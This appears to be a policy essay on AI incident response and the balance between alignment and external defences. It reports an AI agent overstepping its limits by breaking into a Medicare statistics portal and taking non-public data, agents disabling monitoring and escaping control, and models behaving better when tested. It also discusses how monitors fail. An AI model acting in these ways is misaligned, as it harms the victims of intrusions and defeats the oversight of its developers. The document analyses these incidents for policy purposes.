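In June 2026, an AI agent inside OpenAI was assigned to research medical spending, running without the usual safeguards of the public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister gave to the Australian parliament. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. It read parts of internal program files and retrieved some non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

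| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach by this date | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's staff see the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw | 88 |
| 19 September | The news has reached the Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security officials | 92 |

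Well over half of the 92 days passed before OpenAI noticed what its agent had done. It found out only by reviewing its records of billions of training and test runs after the Hugging Face attack. The portal's own defences had not detected the breach, and the Australian government learned of it from OpenAI.

OpenAI then waited about four weeks before warning the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), it wanted to finish investigating so that it could give a detailed account, and it has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI apologised for the breach and for its response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). The government lost another nine days, partly because the warning went to an inbox for public tip-offs that staff checked once a day. The direct effects were minor, but for almost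 three months anyone else who found the same flaw could have used it.

### Would a reporting deadline have helped?

California's SB 53, which covers the most advanced AI models, gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if the public faces an imminent threat, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. New York and Illinois have also passed reporting requirements, as the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed sets deadlines for each kind of harm. The last column below assumes that each rule covered the Medicare breach and that the reporting period began on 12 August.

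| Place | Time allowed | Latest date for a report |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days (24 hours in an emergency) | 27 August |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach | 17 August |
| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August |
| Australia | No rule for AI developers yet | – |

The warning would have come two weeks earlier under California's deadline and nearly four weeks earlier under New York's. Neither deadline would have shortened the 54 days OpenAI took to notice, so better monitoring could have saved more time than any deadline.

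California's SB 53 didn't cover the Hugging Face attack, according to Pho (2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). As passed, the law counts losing control of a model as a critical incident only if someone dies or is injured, though a separate provision covers models that deceive their developers. An agency in Canberra also wouldn't learn from a report to California's emergency office that its server needs repair. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked the state to strengthen it after the attack (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

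In November the Australian government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the breach. One is to consider compulsory, time-limited reporting, but EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review set no rule or start date. The government also plans a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify it "rapidly".

A short deadline produces incomplete reports, which was OpenAI's reason for waiting. The EU's cybersecurity rules for essential services deal with this by splitting the report into stages. An operator sends a brief warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours and a final report within a month. The same stages would suit AI developers, provided the first warning also goes to the victim.

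### Stopping the spread

When software causes harm, people may be too slow to contain it. On 6 May 2010 a large automated sell order, and the trading programs that reacted to it, sent American share prices down by several per cent within minutes. A safety mechanism at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused trading in the main share-index future for five seconds. Prices steadied and began to recover before anyone knew what had caused the fall. Exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

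A five-second pause in trading does little harm, but switching off a hospital's computers is very disruptive. On 14 May 2021, criminals encrypted files belonging to Ireland's public health service and demanded a ransom. Managers had to shut down the whole national network, which protected the remaining files but left doctors without records, scans and test results, even at sites the criminals hadn't reached. If the network had been divided into separate compartments, managers could have closed some and kept the rest running.

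They could also have acted earlier. An independent review by the accountants PwC found that the criminals had got in eight weeks before the encryption began, through a spreadsheet attached to an email. The day before it began, a security supplier warned of unresolved threats on at least 16 systems, and staff responded by restarting servers.

### Backups and manual operation

The Irish service needed four months to recover. By 21 September 2021, its staff had decrypted every server and restored all but 12 of 1,087 applications. The attack had cost it about €80 million by late 2022. The recovery depended on luck, because the criminals handed over the decryption key for free after six days. The service copied its data to offline tape only occasionally, and the reviewers thought rebuilding from those copies would have taken much longer and probably lost data.

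Organisations hit by ransomware tend to recover faster and at lower cost when their backups survive, according to a 2024 survey of nearly 3,000 victims by the security company Sophos. The median recovery cost was $3 million where the attackers had damaged the backups and $375,000 where they had not. About 26 per cent of the first group recovered fully within a week, compared with 46 per cent of the second. Sophos sells protection against such attacks, and organisations with poorly protected backups probably have other weaknesses, so backups may not explain the whole eightfold difference in cost. But even a much smaller effect would justify the price of keeping a copy offline.

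Manual operation can restore service before computer systems are repaired. In December 2015, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. The power companies sent workers to close the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours, though their control systems took months to repair. Irish hospitals fell back on pen and paper but still had to cancel many appointments. Treating a patient can be harder to do manually than closing a breaker because a doctor may need years of test results. Manual operation is therefore a better investment for a power company or waterworks than for a hospital, which also needs a readable copy of its records.

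Patients can die before a hospital restores its computers after a ransomware attack. In *Hacked to Pieces?* (2023), McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay studied such attacks on American hospitals. About 3 in 100 of the older patients in their data normally died in hospital, compared with about 4 in 100 of those already there when an attack began. They estimated that attacks between 2016 and 2021 killed 42 to 67 of these patients.

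### Vaccines and treatments in 100 days

After a biological attack, recovery depends largely on how soon doctors have a vaccine or treatment. CEPI, an international organisation that funds vaccines, wants a new vaccine ready for emergency use within 100 days after scientists sequence a pathogen. Regulators first authorised a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine after 326 days. Modellers at Imperial College London estimated that meeting the 100-day goal would have prevented about 8.3 million deaths by the end of 2021.

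Moderna settled the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's sequence, and the first volunteer received a dose about nine weeks later. Trials and manufacturing took most of the remaining time. AI that designs vaccines faster would therefore save little time unless it also shortened those stages.

Preparation can make the response to an outbreak much faster. When Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola, broke out in Uganda in 2022, the first trial vaccine doses arrived 79 days after officials declared the outbreak, when the last patient had already gone home. When the virus broke out there again in 2025, doses were already in the country, and a trial started within four days. But stockpiles help only against pathogens that someone has anticipated, and an attacker may choose or build one that nobody expected.

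Existing drugs can fill part of the gap. Britain's RECOVERY trial showed that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that hospitals everywhere already had, cut deaths among COVID-19 patients on ventilators by about a third. The trial took about 100 days from drafting the protocol to announcing the result. It was quick because it enrolled patients across the whole health service under one simple protocol, and a government can prepare such a protocol in advance.

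Whether 100 days is soon enough depends on the defences that act earlier. If infections double every four days, one case becomes more than 33 million in 100 days. If cleaner air and masks lengthen the doubling time to 20 days, one case becomes 32 over the same period. Early detection also gives doctors more time.

### Learning from incidents

Australia ordered its departments to review the security of outdated computer systems after the breach of the Medicare portal, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026). One incident thus prompted hardening at many sites. Developers and governments elsewhere can also learn from the breach, because the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists it under *Services Australia*. Such catalogues can show that a kind of failure happens but not how often, because they rely heavily on press reports, miss incidents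 that nobody publicises, and don't count the occasions when agents behaved well.

Aviation gets fuller records of mistakes by protecting people who report their own. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days usually avoids a penalty. AI developers have no comparable protection. Boone (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that when California sued OpenAI in November 2026, the state's complaint cited the company's own report that its agents had disabled monitoring. A developer could conclude that publishing less is safer, which is a good argument for making reports compulsory.

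### Who pays?

California's suit against OpenAI is an early test of whether a court will hold a developer liable for what its agents did on their own. The state accuses OpenAI of unfair competition and of being a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct endangers the community at large. It alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times in testing and then withheld the details (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). It also alleges that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable, which OpenAI's decision to continue the test after an alert in June 2026 seems to support. The company replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

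The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. The total would be $200,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI, if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers. The state has also asked the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from its risky practices, which could matter more than the penalties.

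*It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) says the public should not have to pay to protect itself from OpenAI's experiments. This principle is appealing because hospitals and websites now bear most of the cost of hardening. But Hugging Face and Services Australia had flaws in their own systems that a criminal could have used. If developers paid for everything, the owners of weak systems would have less reason to repair them.

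Florida's separate suit over ChatGPT includes a claim of strict liability, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm its product causes even if it took reasonable care. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a narrower criminal offence that Australia is considering, which would apply only if a company had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by its model.

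Liability motivates a developer to prevent harm only up to the amount it could pay. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, and its developer is worth $100 billion. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer's expected loss is only $100 million, so it has too little reason to spend more than that on prevention. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, and insurers can require precautions such as offline backups before they sell a policy.

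Insurers limit what they will cover, though. Lloyd's of London told its members in 2022 to exclude the most damaging state-backed attacks from their cyber policies, and American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies since January 2026. Their caution makes sense, because insurance works best when losses are independent, and one fault in a popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once.

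### Harm that nobody can undo

Exchanges can cancel trades and hospitals can rebuild servers, but nobody can recall medical records that thieves have published. If a tenth of the damage from an attack is permanent from the start, even a perfect recovery prevents at most nine-tenths of it.

A fast response can still limit how many people suffer permanent harm. For example, a vaccine developed during an epidemic protects people who haven't yet caught the disease, though it comes too late for those who have died. A response only works if the harm spreads slowly enough for someone to intervene and people are still able to act. Nobody could act after human extinction or a permanent loss of control to AI, so a response couldn't limit the damage from either.

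## How should effort be divided between alignment and external defences?

Whether funders should invest more in safer AI models or in better external defences depends largely on how many harmful attempts use an aligned model and how many the existing defences already stop.

### A simple model of losses

Suppose attackers make *n* attempts in a year, and a share *s* of them go through aligned models. Those models stop a share *a* of the attempts made through them. External defences then stop a share *h* of all the attempts that remain. Each success does damage *D*, and the victims later recover a share *r* of it. The loss for the year is:

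loss = *n*(1 − *sa*)(1 − *h*)*D*(1 − *r*)

The numbers in this example are invented. Attackers make 100 attempts, 60 of them through aligned models. The models stop 90 per cent of those 60, which leaves 46 attempts in total. Defences stop half of the 46, so 23 succeed. Each does $10 million of damage, for a total of $230 million. The victims recover a fifth of that, so the final loss is $184 million.

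| Improvement | Saving if 60% of attempts use aligned models | Saving if 20% do |
|---|---|---|
| Models stop 99% instead of 90% | $21.6 million | $7.2 million |
| Defences stop 60% instead of 50% | $36.8 million | $65.6 million |
| Victims recover 30% instead of 20% | $23 million | $41 million |

Better defences save more than better models here because 40 of the 46 remaining attempts did not involve an aligned model. The gap widens if attackers switch to models that don't refuse. If only 20 per cent of attempts go through aligned models, the loss rises to $328 million, and better defences save about nine times as much as better models.

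More generally, adding one percentage point to *a* saves more than adding one to *h* only if *s* is greater than 1/(1 + *a* − *h*). In the example, the threshold is about 71 per cent. Alignment is therefore the better use of effort against misuse when most attackers depend on aligned models, which is most likely for abilities that only the newest closed models have.

The result changes when a developer's own misaligned AI causes the harm. Then *n* is the number of times the AI would do harm if nobody had aligned it, and *s* is 1 because no attacker is choosing between models. Suppose the AI can get past nearly all barriers, so *h* is only 0.05. Raising *a* from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the loss by 90 per cent, while raising *h* to 0.15 cuts it by about 11 per cent. Even if the barriers already stopped half of the harmful acts, raising that share to 60 per cent would cut the loss by only a fifth.

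### What the model leaves out

The formula leaves out cost. If the better models in the first example cost $5 million and the better defences cost $30 million, each dollar spent on models saves $4.32 and each dollar spent on defences saves $1.23, which reverses the ranking. Such a difference in cost is plausible because one developer can improve a model for everybody, while thousands of organisations have to install their own defences.

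Nobody knows *n* or *D* with much confidence, but funders don't need good estimates of them to work out whether better models or better defences would save more. Both numbers multiply the whole formula, so doubling either one doubles the value of both improvements. Funders do need good estimates to decide how much to spend in total.

However, an average can hide the attacks that do the most damage. If 99 attacks would each do $1 million of damage and one would do $901 million, the average is still $10 million. A defence that stops the 99 small attacks but misses the large one would have a 99 per cent success rate and prevent less than 10 per cent of the damage.

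The formula also assumes that alignment and defences fail independently. If an AI's training fails one time in ten and a monitor misses half of the resulting harmful acts, harm gets past both one time in twenty. But if the monitor is a copy of the same AI with the same fault, it may miss all of them, which would raise the rate to one in ten.

Another omission is how attackers react. Criminals who can't get into one hospital may try another, so the country gains less from a hospital's defences than the hospital does.

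The formula works least well for irreversible harm. After human extinction, *r* would be zero, and no dollar figure for *D* would mean much. A government could instead set a maximum acceptable probability for such an event, then look for the cheapest way to stay below it. For example, if alignment fails one time in 100 and the limit is one in 1,000, external defences would have to stop nine in ten failures. If no defence can do that against a very capable AI, the government has to demand better alignment or prevent anyone from building the system.

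### What each side receives

Nobody publishes a complete budget for either alignment or external defences, but some funders announce their grants. In July 2025 the UK AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers. Earlier that year Open Philanthropy had invited proposals for about $40 million of technical safety research.

The sums announced for external defences have been larger. In September 2026, OpenAI committed $1 billion to help water systems, electricity providers, local governments and other essential services defend themselves, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). Up to £300 million has been announced for Britain's AI Biosecurity Lab.

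These two commitments are more than twenty times as large as the two for alignment research, but the comparison is misleading because it leaves out what AI companies spend on aligning their own models. OpenAI's billion covers training, technical support, partnerships and subsidised access to its own security models and tools, according to the company's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders*. Providing that access presumably costs OpenAI less than the stated value.

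The money will also be spread thinly. The United States has roughly 50,000 community water systems and 6,000 hospitals. If they alone shared the $1 billion equally, each would get about $18,000, far less than a security specialist earns in a year.

The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, supports both alignment and external defences. According to Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI*, it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, covering engineered pandemics, the security of critical systems, the safety of AI models, and AI's effects on young people. The foundation's larger totals cannot be used as figures for external defences because they include other work. It plans to spend $25 billion on resilience and medical research combined "in the years ahead", and the $1 billion it pledged in March 2026 would also pay for health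 research and for work on jobs and the economy (Fortune, 2026).

Ordinary security budgets are far larger than any of these sums. The research company Gartner forecast that organisations worldwide would spend about $213 billion on information security in 2025. Most of that spending would have been necessary even without AI, and much of it protects large companies that can afford it.

Climate policy has better figures, including the 27 per cent share for adaptation that Bernardi and colleagues cite from the OECD. Adaptation gets less than cutting emissions partly because a solar farm earns money by selling electricity, while a flood wall usually earns nothing. In AI, alignment brings a commercial return because customers want models that behave well, so companies will pay for some alignment research without outside funding. Public or charitable money probably adds more where nobody expects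 a profit, such as protecting a small town's water system or researching rare model faults that customers would never notice.

### Five criteria for choosing

Even complete figures on costs and savings would not settle the choice, because people also care about fairness and freedom. In 1998, the injury researcher Carol Runyan proposed adding a third dimension to Haddon's matrix to account for such values. Planners first use the matrix to list possible measures, then judge each one by criteria such as effectiveness, cost, freedom, equity and feasibility. They can add their own criteria and decide how much weight to give each.

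Researchers still use this approach. *Preventing overdoses involving stimulants* (Hughto, Rich and colleagues, 2024) describes a project to reduce drug deaths in four parts of Massachusetts and Rhode Island. The criteria for choosing measures include cost, feasibility, acceptability, equity and how soon a measure could take effect. Working groups of local people help make the choice, because measures without local support are less likely to work.

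The table below applies Runyan's criteria to two ways of protecting hospitals from ransom attacks.

| Criterion | Train a closed model to refuse hacking requests | Keep offline backups at every hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Stops many direct requests, but attackers can switch models | Speeds recovery whichever tool the attackers used, but doesn't prevent the theft of records |
| Cost | One developer pays for each new model | Every hospital pays every year |
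| Freedom | Hinders some honest security work | Restricts nobody |
| Equity | Protects rich and poor hospitals alike | Favours hospitals that can afford it |
| Feasibility | One company can do it within months | Thousands of hospitals need staff to set up and test the copies |

A government can correct some of these weaknesses with money. It can address the equity problem by paying for backups at poor hospitals, but it can't pay to stop attackers from downloading another model. But a developer can train its model to refuse harmful requests long before thousands of hospitals have working backups, so refusals are the better temporary measure.

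Adding up scores for each criterion can rank an ineffective measure highly. A leaflet about choosing good passwords is cheap, fair, voluntary and easy to distribute, but would probably achieve as little as the television messages about seat belts did. Planners should drop measures that don't work before comparing the rest on the other criteria.

### Who should pay?

The organisations with the weakest defences often have the least to spend. Axios notes that operators of critical infrastructure have long lacked the budget, staff and time to improve their security. Zaremba wants the OpenAI Foundation to concentrate on organisations with fewer resources, since large companies can pay for their own defences.

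Developers have a weak incentive to prevent harm that falls on other people. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to the early American meatpacking, steamboat and mining industries, where firms competed by neglecting safety. They argue that this kind of competition ends once regulation makes companies bear the cost of poor safety. In self-driving cars, for example, Cruise had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo and fell behind partly because it lost its licence.

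Liability works best when investigators can trace the harm to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that tracing harm is fairly easy after a car crash and very hard with social media. AI misuse is often hard to trace too, because a hospital may never learn which model, if any, helped the criminals who attacked it. A levy on all large developers could pay for defences without anyone having to prove which model was involved. But a careful developer would then pay as much as a careless one, so a levy would work better alongside liability than in place of it.

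Voluntary help can start sooner than a levy, which needs a law, but the giver decides who receives it and for how long. A water utility that builds its security around subsidised access to OpenAI's models will depend on what the company later charges.

### Does progress on one side help the other?

In the loss model, progress on either side makes further progress on the other less valuable. If a developer's own AI is the only source of harm, raising *a* from 0.9 to 0.99 leaves a tenth as many harmful acts for the defences to stop, so any improvement in those defences is worth a tenth as much.

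Alignment can also make defences cheaper. An AI that reliably does what a utility asks and reports everything it finds can look for flaws in the utility's software at a price the utility can afford. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that Google found more potential flaws in open-source software after adding language models to its testing tools. In biology, OpenAI has given vetted developers and US government partners access to a specialised model for pandemic preparedness, according to its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

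Alignment can also make defence harder if developers train models to refuse the kind of help that Hugging Face needed after the attack. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that determined attackers could train their own tools while defenders went without. Giving vetted users access reduces this problem, although small organisations may struggle to pass the vetting.

Better defences could also tempt developers to release riskier models, much as the Peltzman effect predicts that people will drive less carefully in safer cars. In the invented example, suppose the share of attempts that defences stop rises from 50 to 60 per cent, and the developer responds by relaxing its model's refusals. Some relaxation would be reasonable, since refusals also inconvenience honest users, but the benefit of the better defences disappears entirely if the share of attempts the model stops falls from 90 to about 71 per cent.

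Nobody appears to have measured whether AI developers behave this way, but they have a commercial reason to. Zaremba describes resilience as a way for society to "maximize" AI's benefits while reducing its risks, and the foundation's stake in OpenAI gains value when the company sells more. The foundation's grants are no less useful to a hospital because of this, but the commercial interest is a reason for someone other than the developer to judge whether outside defences are good enough to justify a release.

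### Resilience first

Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the effort into external defences. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would give institutions time to adapt. They put the main defences against misuse outside the model because, as they argued earlier, a model can't detect the harmful purpose of an ordinary request. They think the same defences would help against misaligned AI.

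Narayanan and Kapoor also base their case on how uncertain the risks are. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from millions of past crashes, but nobody has comparable records for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' estimates differ by orders of magnitude. The two therefore want governments to prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them prove wrong. Early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers meet this test. Requiring a licence to develop AI, by contrast, restricts people on the basis of predictions that many reasonable people reject.

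This argument is persuasive for measures such as backups and cleaner air, which are useful whatever AI turns out to be. It is weaker for their proposal that governments promote competition and open-weight models, which they accept could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course, but no government can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

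They also argue that an AI would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it access to consequential decisions. An AI that misread its instructions would fail at that stage. The agents that broke into Hugging Face used access that nobody had meant to give them, so expanding an AI's access carefully isn't enough by itself.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the case in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They now stress that AI is transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still think the speed of human and organisational change will limit its effects. They favour a portfolio that includes alignment, and call resilience its most neglected part. Given the size of ordinary security budgets, "neglected" describes resilience at small utilities better than at large companies.

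Much of the answer depends on whether AI can soon take over AI research, which could leave institutions with far less time to adapt. Kapoor and colleagues take this possibility seriously and are testing it. In their first results, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. The researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

### Defensive technology first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants people to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as better vaccines, more secure software and ways to clean indoor air. He called the idea "d/acc" in *My techno-optimism* (2023). The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" can stand for defence, decentralisation or democracy.

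External defences are attractive because they let people protect themselves without trusting anyone to control AI for them. A government that decided who could build powerful models might use that power against its opponents, whereas an air filter gives nobody power over anyone else. Buterin suggests that societies tend to be freer where defence is easy, citing mountainous Switzerland as an example.

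Many technologies that help defenders also help attackers, including tools that find software flaws. Programming languages that prevent memory errors are a better choice for defence, because attackers gain almost nothing from them.

Defensive inventions such as seat belts also protect nobody until people adopt them. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* attributes the fall in road deaths from around 1970 to speed limits and changed attitudes to drink-driving, as well as safer cars. A funder who pays only for the invention could leave most of the work undone.

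Buterin doesn't think defensive technology would be enough if superintelligent AI arrived within a few years. In *d/acc: one year later* (2025), he considered giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to gain time to prepare. In that situation, his position is partly an argument for slowing AI development.

### Alignment first

The case for alignment is strongest if a future AI will be more capable than the people and systems trying to contain it, because most barriers would then fail. Alignment also applies to every copy of a model, whereas a secure network protects only its owner. Zaremba says OpenAI's early team believed that making AI benefit society depended mainly on solving alignment, but he now calls alignment "only one part of the puzzle".

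External defences increasingly use AI themselves, which strengthens the case for alignment work. If a misaligned model writes a hospital's software and monitors its network, the failure of alignment lowers *h* as well as *a*. Successful alignment could raise both, because trustworthy AI could design vaccines and repair software, whereas better locks and backups don't make any AI more trustworthy.

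But developers can't measure *a* well, because models may behave better when they suspect a test. If a developer thinks *a* is 99 per cent and it is really 90, losses will be ten times what the developer expects. If a defence is thought to stop 50 per cent of attempts and really stops 41, losses will be less than a fifth higher than expected.

More money for alignment research may also buy little progress. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, doesn't believe researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI. If the problem will take many years, that is a reason to start early and to avoid making everything else depend on a solution arriving in time.

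Prioritising alignment is most convincing as advice to the developers of the most capable systems, because only they can change those systems directly. That advice is much less useful to a hospital or a health ministry, which has to protect people from models it didn't build.

### Slowing development to gain time

Some people think neither alignment nor external defences can improve fast enough while AI advances at its present speed. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), explains that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower growth in capabilities so that "risk prevention has time to keep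 up".

Anthropic then acted on its own, delaying the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement. A reader, Roger Dearnaley, added that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety.

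Anthropic will also experiment with a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants a law that would initially set this period at 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to stop AI from advancing its own development faster than people can check the results.

The AI Futures Project estimated how much time these measures would gain. Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. ("ASI" means artificial superintelligence.) The estimates for waiting periods assume that developers keep to them throughout the period of fastest progress.

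| Measure | Estimate by Lifland's group | Estimate by Gould and Bostock |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one training run | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later | – |
| 14-day wait | AI automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all office work about 4 weeks later | Superintelligence arrives 37 days later |
| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months later and 3.5 to 5 months later | 126 days later, for a 60-day wait |

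The training delay has so little effect because Anthropic's other research continues. A waiting period has a larger effect, but it is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland thinks the estimate of two to three days is a little too low and calls the results for the longer wait highly uncertain. Because both sets of figures come from the same forecasting model, their broad agreement doesn't confirm that the model is right.

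Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. His view is compatible with the estimate of two to three days. A six-week delay can take away a large part of Anthropic's lead while hardly changing when dangerous AI arrives, because its competitors carry on.

Amodei had hoped that slowing down might gain a year or two, but Gould and Bostock conclude that his current proposals would not. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the situation to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is proposing to slow from 90 kilometres an hour to 85, when the driver ought to stop.

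Lifland's group also wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international slowdown with China, because it expects safe superintelligence to require many more years than the American lead allows. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He fears that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first, and believes that companies can build it safely. His measures may be worth their drawbacks if safe development needs only a little more time, but if it needs many years, they are far too small and only an international agreement could provide enough time.

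Even a delay of a few months could help external defences. If the next advance in hacking came four months later, about a third of the plants that stop for maintenance once a year would have an extra chance to install fixes before it arrived. Alignment researchers might correct a known fault in that time, but they probably wouldn't solve a problem that Lifland expects to take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that slowing change can provide valuable time, though they object to preserving existing institutions for their own sake. Someone also has to pay for the work done during the delay, because a utility with nobody to install the fixes will be just as exposed four months later.
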